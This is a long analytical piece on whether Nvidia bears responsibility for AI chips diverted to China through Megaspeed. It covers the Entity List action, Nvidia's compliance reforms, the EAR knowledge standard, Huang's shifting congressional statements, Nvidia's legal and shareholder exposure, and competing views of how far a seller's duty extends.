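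BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that any of them had diverted a chip. BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe there is such a risk, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, so the listing is weak evidence about what Megaspeed did.

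As of 4 December, nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed. The company says it obeys the law. It also says that Alice Huang left in 2025 and that it is conducting an internal investigation (Associated Press, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). Jensen Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia is a witness in the Justice Department's smuggling investigations.

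#### Whether the government should have warned Nvidia

The listing came 17 months after BIS agents visited Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal as Nvidia Faces Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). BIS also had a quicker tool, the "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. Meeks, who has criticised Huang, has also asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

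Nvidia has a fair point. The government suspected Megaspeed from 2024 but left it free to buy, and Nvidia deserves some credit for going further than the law required. Investigators may have wanted to see where the servers went, which they could not do once the supply stopped. But even without a formal letter, Nvidia had reason to think something might be wrong, because its chief executive had heard about the investigation in 2024 and Commerce asked for records on one customer by name in May 2025.

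### The reforms of November 2026

Nvidia announced changes to its compliance programme on 17 and 30 November. Each change deals with something that went wrong with Megaspeed, though some would not have caught it.

The first was a board committee on national security and export controls, with three directors led by Suzanne Nora Johnson. Nvidia said its existing trade-compliance and national-security teams would report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. In 2025 such a committee should have heard about the no-sell listing even if Huang had not, and could have stopped him from giving a public assurance that left it out. It would not necessarily have learned of his relationship with Alice Huang unless someone disclosed it. The committee must meet at least once a quarter. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported an average of about $1 billion of goods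 every three months, so the committee would need to hear of urgent cases between meetings.

Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer, which is its most direct response to the confusion over who ran the checks. One person with a complete file should at least be able to say when Nvidia blocked a customer. The officer's independence is less certain. Paoletto reports that the officer was initially going to report to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, and then, according to the announcement of Huang's return, to the board's governance committee. By 30 November, Nvidia had decided that the officer would report to both the chief executive and the board. An officer who suspected a customer close to the chief executive would need to be able to speak to the directors privately.

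Martin reports that a new intelligence team at Nvidia will assess the national-security risks of customers as well as products. Such a team could have learned what Nvidia did not know about Megaspeed's affiliates, because company registers and trade records were open to Nvidia as well as to reporters. It might also have looked harder at Megaspeed's links to 7Road. But the team's head reports to Huang, so it has the same weakness as the compliance officer.

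Fleet Intelligence, the software Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use, would have helped only partly with Megaspeed. A server in a box is switched off and cannot report anything. But Nvidia could have compared the serial numbers it had shipped with those that had enrolled, and asked why hundreds of machines had still not appeared after six months. It would then have known which boxes to ask about before its staff arrived. The software would not have shown who owned Megaspeed or who was renting its chips.

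#### The remote-access rules

The government, not Nvidia, came up with the rules that BIS issued on 19 November, but Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. The new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries would probably have affected Megaspeed most. Its suppliers would have had to apply to BIS before shipping, and BIS was already investigating the company from 2024. The government, rather than Nvidia and the server makers, would then have decided whether Megaspeed should get the chips.

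The separate licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies would have applied if Megaspeed was renting chips to them on any scale. About 330 B200s in one data centre are enough to cross the threshold, a tiny fraction of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs. But the requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a server maker two steps away from the person using a chip may know very little.

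The rules will also slow honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Nvidia wants Congress to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, which would make them harder to challenge in court.

Nothing Nvidia announced would clearly have fixed the problem with the server makers. The company promised to integrate compliance with the teams that deal with its partners, which may lead it to notify them promptly when it blocks a customer, but it did not commit to doing so. The gap no longer matters much for Megaspeed, because the Entity List binds every exporter, but it would matter if Nvidia came to distrust another company that the government had not yet listed.

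## Who is responsible for a diverted chip

Suppose a server maker sells servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that Nvidia has privately blocked, and the buyer ships them to Shanghai without a licence. The buyer is plainly responsible, and the server maker may be too. Whether Nvidia shares the blame depends on the kind of responsibility. A court would ask whether Nvidia broke the law, and shareholders would ask whether its directors had monitored the risk. Someone could clear Nvidia on both counts and still think it should have prevented the sale.

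### What the export rules count as knowledge

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller that breaks the EAR even if the seller believed that the export needed no licence. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei that Seagate had believed were lawful. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which in practice means that the seller knew its conduct was unlawful.

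Many of the disputed sales were to countries for which the seller needed a licence at the time only if the buyer was Chinese-owned or the seller knew the goods were going somewhere forbidden. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. The EAR treat "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, so carelessness alone is probably not enough. In 2004 BIS proposed a stricter test, based on what a reasonable person would think more likely than not, but later withdrew it.

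BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732, applies this definition to ordinary sales. Without red flags, an exporter may rely on what the buyer says and has no general duty to "go behind" it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must look into it. Under a part of the guidance that Senator Warren quoted in the June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, an exporter who cannot explain the red flag and sells anyway risks having had "knowledge".

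An exporter can't defend itself by saying it chose not to look. The guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind", and BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge, and a failure to pass such information to senior staff as self-blinding. If Representative Meeks is right that nobody was really in charge of export compliance at Nvidia, that could hurt the company legally as well as politically.

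Some of Nvidia's critics describe a broader duty than the rules impose. *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026), a columnist's reply to Huang's defenders, argues that US companies must question potential customers, verify the answers and refuse suspicious deals. That is correct once there is a red flag. Without one, these steps are good practice rather than a general legal duty.

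Section 764.2 extends liability beyond the person who ships the goods. Paragraph (b) forbids causing, aiding or permitting someone else's violation. Paragraph (e) forbids selling, financing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has happened or is about to happen. Nvidia could therefore be liable for a server that another company built, sold and sent to China, but only if Nvidia knew enough about the violation.

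### Three sales

#### A direct sale to a suspect buyer

Suppose Nvidia sells boards directly to a young cloud company in Singapore that will not say which data centre they are for. In its guidance of 13 May 2025 on advanced chips, BIS advised exporters to check when a new buyer was founded, who ultimately owned it and whether its data centre could run the hardware. If Nvidia asks and gets documents that answer its questions before it sells, it has probably done its duty, even if the documents are clever forgeries. If it sells without asking and the chips go to China, BIS would have a good case that Nvidia had reason to know they would.

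Ownership is an exception, because a sale to a buyer whose ultimate parent is Chinese needs a licence whatever Nvidia believes about the buyer. Nvidia could therefore face a civil penalty for an unlicensed sale even if it had inquired carefully, although BIS would normally count the inquiry in Nvidia's favour.

#### A sale to a server maker whose customer diverts

If Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan with no sign of trouble, and the server maker's customer sends the finished machines to Shenzhen, the customer has broken the rules. Nvidia's sale was lawful at the time, and finding out later does not change that. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the participants deceived even the server maker's own compliance staff. If they are right, it would be hard to show that Nvidia knew about the diversion.

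Nvidia sometimes knows whom the machines are for, and that changes the answer. It would struggle to defend supplying chips for a company that it had itself blocked on suspicion of diversion. So it matters that, according to the House majority, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about a block. Keeping a block private is not a violation. But if Nvidia then filled an order that it knew was for the blocked company, BIS could argue that Nvidia had aided whatever the company did with the chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia knowingly filled such an order.

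#### Continued sales after a press report

In the last case, a newspaper reports that US officials suspect a customer of diversion while Nvidia has another order waiting. The article cannot make earlier sales unlawful, but Nvidia now has the information. A detailed article based on records is presumably a red flag, though an anonymous rumour may not be. Nvidia should hold the order, put the allegations to the customer, match serial numbers and record why it is satisfied. Shipping without doing any of this would come closer to "conscious disregard" than anything in the server maker's case.

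The records request and the unopened boxes may matter more in Megaspeed's case than the press reports, because both apparently came before the New York Times published its investigation in October 2025. If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only that month, rather than in June, it might have supplied the company for four months without resolving a red flag. Even then, BIS would have to show that Nvidia was aware of a high probability of diversion, and a refused inspection might not be enough on its own.

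### "Any customer it believed"

Huang made the same qualified denial in both of his written statements to Congress. In the Senate version, he wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. This describes only Huang's belief about what Nvidia believed at the time, so showing that it was untrue would require evidence that Nvidia believed a customer was diverting chips to China, or would do so, and sold to it anyway.

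The EAR require less than that. A sales manager can think a buyer is very probably sending servers to China and carefully avoid reaching a conclusion.

| What Nvidia's staff know about a buyer that is diverting chips | Is Huang's formula still true? | Is it "knowledge" under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| They have seen proof and accept it | No | Yes |
| Several reliable sources have told them, but they have not made up their minds | Arguably | Probably |
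| They suspect it strongly and avoid asking | Arguably | Probably |
| They have noticed one unexplained red flag | Yes | Not necessarily, but they must inquire before selling |
| They have seen convincing false papers and no red flags | Yes | No |

The second and third rows are the problem. In those cases Nvidia could be breaking the law while Huang's sentence remained arguably true.

The word "customer" narrows the formula further. At the Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power, including to users who might have links to the Chinese military. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang called this one of the challenges, "because obviously they're not my customers". He did not deny having a duty, and he added that knowing the end users was a real problem "for us". But if "customer" in the prepared statement also means only direct buyers, the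 statement leaves out most of the companies in the smuggling cases. Megaspeed, for example, bought its servers from server makers, although Huang discussed it as if it were a customer.

A seller can also know that some of its chips will be diverted without knowing that any particular sale will lead to diversion. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025 was equivalent to about 3.4 million chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 would be about 4 per cent of that total, which is not a high probability for an average order. But if all the smuggled chips passed through resellers and young cloud companies that bought a tenth of the total, about 40 per cent of the chips sold to that group would have been smuggled. The tenth is only an illustration, and courts do not decide such cases by averages. Still, the calculation suggests that a seller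 that looks only at its overall record can miss a serious risk in one part of its business.

### Two statements in three days

Huang gave the House committees a five-page statement on 1 December and the Senate Banking Committee a shorter one for its hearing on 3 December. Hanson (2026) compared the two in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*.

| Subject | House, 1 December | Senate, 3 December |
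|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
| Reports about Megaspeed | No comparable passage | "I want to get to the bottom of this" |
| Past compliance | He believed that Nvidia "has complied with all applicable export control and national security laws" | No assurance |
| The duty to comply | "unconditional" | "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" |
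| Nvidia's own sales | None to any customer it believed was diverting chips | The same |
| Ability to stop smuggling | No comparable passage | "no company alone can stop smuggling" |

The House sentence about Megaspeed describes what the company did. If investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, that sentence was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake. Such a finding would not make the Senate sentence false, because it describes only what Huang believed. The Senate sentence is in the past tense and gives no date, so it does not rule out that he had changed his mind by the time he wrote it. "I did not believe" also does not mean that he had looked into the matter and concluded that Megaspeed was innocent.

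Huang's apparent reason for the change was "recent media reports", but at least one important report was already out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, noted on 1 December that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up the week before at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The new development by 3 December was that House members had questioned both Huang and Teter. The new wording looks like careful lawyers wrote it, but that is not evidence that the old wording was false.

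Megaspeed may help to settle which sentence is true. It says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would support Huang's House statement if it covered every GPU, rather than only those Megaspeed chose to show the lawyers, and matched the serial numbers Nvidia had shipped.

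It is easier to read too much into the missing assurance about past compliance. Huang told the senators in person that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and the company repeated the claim after the hearing, so he had not abandoned it. He may have wanted room to describe the new compliance posts. Still, a written assurance about every applicable law is risky to give while the Justice Department is investigating a customer, and leaving it out was prudent.

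### Whether Nvidia was wilfully blind

The chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". That political charge differs from willful blindness in law. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It was a patent case, but judges also use the test in criminal cases. The fact here would have to be something like "this buyer is sending our chips to China", whereas the chairmen were complaining about how Huang understood his job.

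Their evidence also fits the political charge better. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority, Huang testified that he did not know that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology, or that the Chinese military used its chips. If so, he had taken remarkably little interest in the reason for the export controls. But this ignorance does not show that he suspected a particular customer and avoided checking. His 260 answers of "I do not recall" or "I don't know" are weak evidence of what he avoided learning in 2025, because they show only what he was able or willing to say in December 2026.

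Nvidia's conduct in 2025 is mixed evidence on whether it deliberately avoided learning about diversion. It sent staff to Megaspeed's sites and stopped selling to the company, which a firm trying to stay ignorant would not usually do. But information seems to have been shared poorly inside Nvidia. The FBI had briefed Nvidia's leaders at least twice on Chinese espionage methods, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), though it is not clear whether Huang attended. Representative Mast told reporters that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip-making company", in a Reuters story reposted as *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026). Outdated controls suggest neglect more than deliberate avoidance. Neglect can still count against Nvidia under BIS's guidance if the neglect kept warnings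 from people who could have acted on them.

### Nvidia's legal exposure

As of 6 December 2026, no US authority had publicly accused Nvidia or Huang of breaking export law. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either. Three days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche was asked on ABC whether the department had evidence of a crime and answered "absolutely not" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). Blanche said the department's investigations involved Nvidia because of the companies it deals with, and that brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China.

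That fits Nvidia's reported role as a witness. Bloomberg reported, as Stanciuc relayed on 2 December, that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company for evidence in its smuggling investigations. Prosecutors need Nvidia's records to show which chips went into which servers, and a deceived supplier is a natural witness against the people who deceived it. Being a witness does not give Nvidia immunity, and Blanche's comments fell well short of exoneration. He said that anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime "will be charged", according to Ma (2026), in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*.

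In giving the department's assurance, Blanche also relied on the investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was not a target. According to Reuters, the department did not formally investigate Huang before President Trump pressed for his return. Its "no evidence" therefore has some of the same weakness as Huang's own "no evidence" in 2025. It is stronger than his because prosecutors had documents and interviews from Nvidia and could demand more. But Blanche serves a president who had publicly taken Huang's side, and Reuters' sources said the conclusion could change as the investigations continued.

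Blanche was speaking only about crimes. BIS could still bring a civil case without having to prove wilfulness. The maximum penalty for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so unlawful sales of $1 billion could in theory cost a company $2 billion. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt Nvidia much more.

The government generally has five years to bring a case. Megaspeed's large imports into Malaysia began in December 2024, so the government could challenge a sale made that month until December 2029, when a different administration will be in office. On the public evidence, a civil case over a few badly handled sales is more likely than a criminal one, and neither looks imminent.

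### What Nvidia owed its shareholders

Diversion can harm Nvidia's shareholders even if Nvidia has broken no export rule, because the US government may respond by refusing export licences. Nvidia warned in its February 2026 annual filing that violations could lead to fines, "criminal sanctions against us, our officers, or our employees" and bans on some of its business. Such warnings protect a company less if they describe as hypothetical a risk that has already happened, and federal judges in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, have allowed suits against companies that did this. Nvidia could answer that it warned about its own violations, and that nobody has shown that it committed any.

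On 1 June 2026 Senator Warren wrote to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, the director who chaired the board's audit committee. She argued that export compliance was squarely within that committee's authority, and asked four questions:

- whether the committee agreed that the diversion of Nvidia products worth billions of dollars was a material legal or regulatory risk
- whether it had reviewed Nvidia's compliance, customer checks and monitoring after sale since the Supermicro charges
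- whether it had commissioned any independent evaluation, for example by external auditors
- what records it had received in support of the claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion

Warren wanted answers by 18 June. It is unclear whether Nvidia gave any. Huang wrote to her that month, but only to decline an invitation to testify at a hearing on 11 June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

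Her first question is hard to answer. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment equals about 0.3 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, and investors might reasonably ignore a loss of that size. If Culper Research was right that China drove more than 20 per cent of that revenue, losing those sales would clearly be material. Even small sums could carry a material legal risk, because one proven violation could endanger licences for much larger sales.

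#### What a lawsuit would have to prove

An investor who sued Nvidia for fraud would have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor lost money as a result. Huang often states his claims as beliefs, but that would not protect him completely. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, Nvidia's statement that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" could mislead an investor who assumed that the company had looked thoroughly.

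Nvidia has been accused before of telling investors too little about who was using its chips. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had not disclosed how much cryptocurrency miners were driving sales of its gaming chips. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Shareholders also sued over the same period, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court let their case go ahead.

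Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where judges have made such suits hard to win since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors are liable only if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Nvidia's board created a committee for export controls only in November 2026, but the audit committee may have been doing some of that work before then. The audit committee's minutes would be the best evidence, so Warren's second and fourth questions were good ones.

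The directors have one partial excuse. Huang told the Senate that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board, so they could not have managed a conflict of interest they did not know about. But they could still have asked why the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

### How far a seller's duty should go

People who agree about what the law requires of Nvidia can still disagree about what more it ought to do. Huang's statements do not settle the question. He was apologising for his affairs when he told the Senate that he took "full responsibility" for his mistakes, and he wrote that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop.

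#### The duty ends with a lawful sale to a vetted buyer

Once a buyer has paid for a chip, Nvidia no longer owns it or decides where it goes, and people do not usually hold sellers responsible for what they cannot control. A clear end to a seller's responsibility also lets companies plan. If Nvidia could be blamed for anything a fourth owner did, it might sell only to a handful of giant cloud companies, which would shut out honest buyers in Malaysia. BIS's guidance partly supports this view, because it lets an exporter rely on a buyer's word when nothing looks wrong.

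But this argument depends mostly on the vetting. Front companies are set up to pass the checks, and a seller that knows this cannot assume that a buyer who passes is legitimate. Nvidia also sometimes stays involved for years after a sale, providing software, repairs and advice. Since it keeps in touch with its products when that earns money, it is not well placed to say that it has lost track of them.

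#### The duty grows with warning signs

On this view, which is close to the law's, a seller owes a great deal of extra care when an order is suspicious but little when it is ordinary. Sellers can then focus their checks on risky orders and mostly leave honest customers alone. The view also explains why people judge Nvidia's conduct in 2025 more harshly than its conduct in 2023, because Nvidia knew more by then, even though the buyers were much the same.

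A company that looks harder finds more warnings and so takes on more duties, which rewards companies that never look. The rule against self-blinding only reduces this problem, because it is aimed at companies that avoid information, not those that merely fail to seek it. Warnings can also be wrong. A short seller or a rival could start a rumour, and a neocloud that lost its chips over a false story would have a real grievance. The risk of a false warning is a good reason to investigate before cutting off a customer permanently, but it does not justify shipping more servers in the meantime.

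#### The company best able to prevent diversion should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, regardless of fault, because that party will then take the precautions worth taking. Nvidia is a strong candidate to bear the cost of diversion because it knows every chip's serial number, can build checks into its products, and sells chips that every neocloud wants.

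The precautions need not be expensive. If tracking and inspection cost $100 a chip, which is only a guess, Nvidia would have spent about $530 million on the roughly 5.3 million chips it sold in fiscal 2026, or a third of one per cent of its compute revenue. If it had to pay $30,000 for each diverted chip, the median estimate of the number diverted in 2024 would imply a bill of $4.2 billion. Nvidia would then have a strong financial reason to spend the smaller sum, provided that the checks worked.

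Nobody can calculate that charge, though, because nobody knows how many chips have been diverted, and charging Nvidia for each one found would give it a reason not to find them. Nvidia is also not always the company that can prevent diversion at the lowest cost, since the server maker knows who placed the order and a neocloud knows who is logged in. The argument is most convincing for precautions that only Nvidia can take, such as building a location check into the chip or promptly telling every server maker when it blocks a buyer.

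#### Policing the chain is the government's task

Only a government can search a warehouse, compel a witness or intercept a message, and voters can remove it if they dislike its choices. Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's role is to comply. The Megaspeed case partly supports him, because Commerce left Megaspeed free to buy chips for two years after it began investigating the company.

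A serious weakness of this view is the government's limited capacity. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, less than Nvidia's compute business took in during half a day the following year. Congress put legal duties on exporters partly because no agency of that size could follow millions of chips. Warren also faults the government. In her opening statement, according to Hendrix's transcript, she asked "why our government let him do that". The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

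Nvidia also helps to make the policy that it says it merely follows. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's summary, Teter testified that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft security conditions for selling H200s to China in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with US agencies. A company that presents its Chinese customers' position to the agencies drafting a security rule bears some responsibility for how well the rule works, even though the government invited Teter to do so and consulting an industry on a draft rule is normal.

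Teter reportedly asked whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The question is a test of this view, and it has some merit. The Commerce Department approved H200 sales to companies that the Pentagon alleges have ties to the Chinese military, including Alibaba and Tencent, which deny it. If those companies are allowed to have the chips, it is unclear how much harm results when another Chinese company gets some of them.

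The administration, however, defends the sales by saying it knows who the users are. In a December 2025 Reuters story, reposted as *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, a White House spokesman contrasted smuggling to "unknown buyers" with exports to "specifically designated end users". The designation means very little if the chips can move freely once they are in China. And if the government sets policy, as Huang says, it has already answered Teter's question, because BIS's January 2026 rule covers transfers within China.
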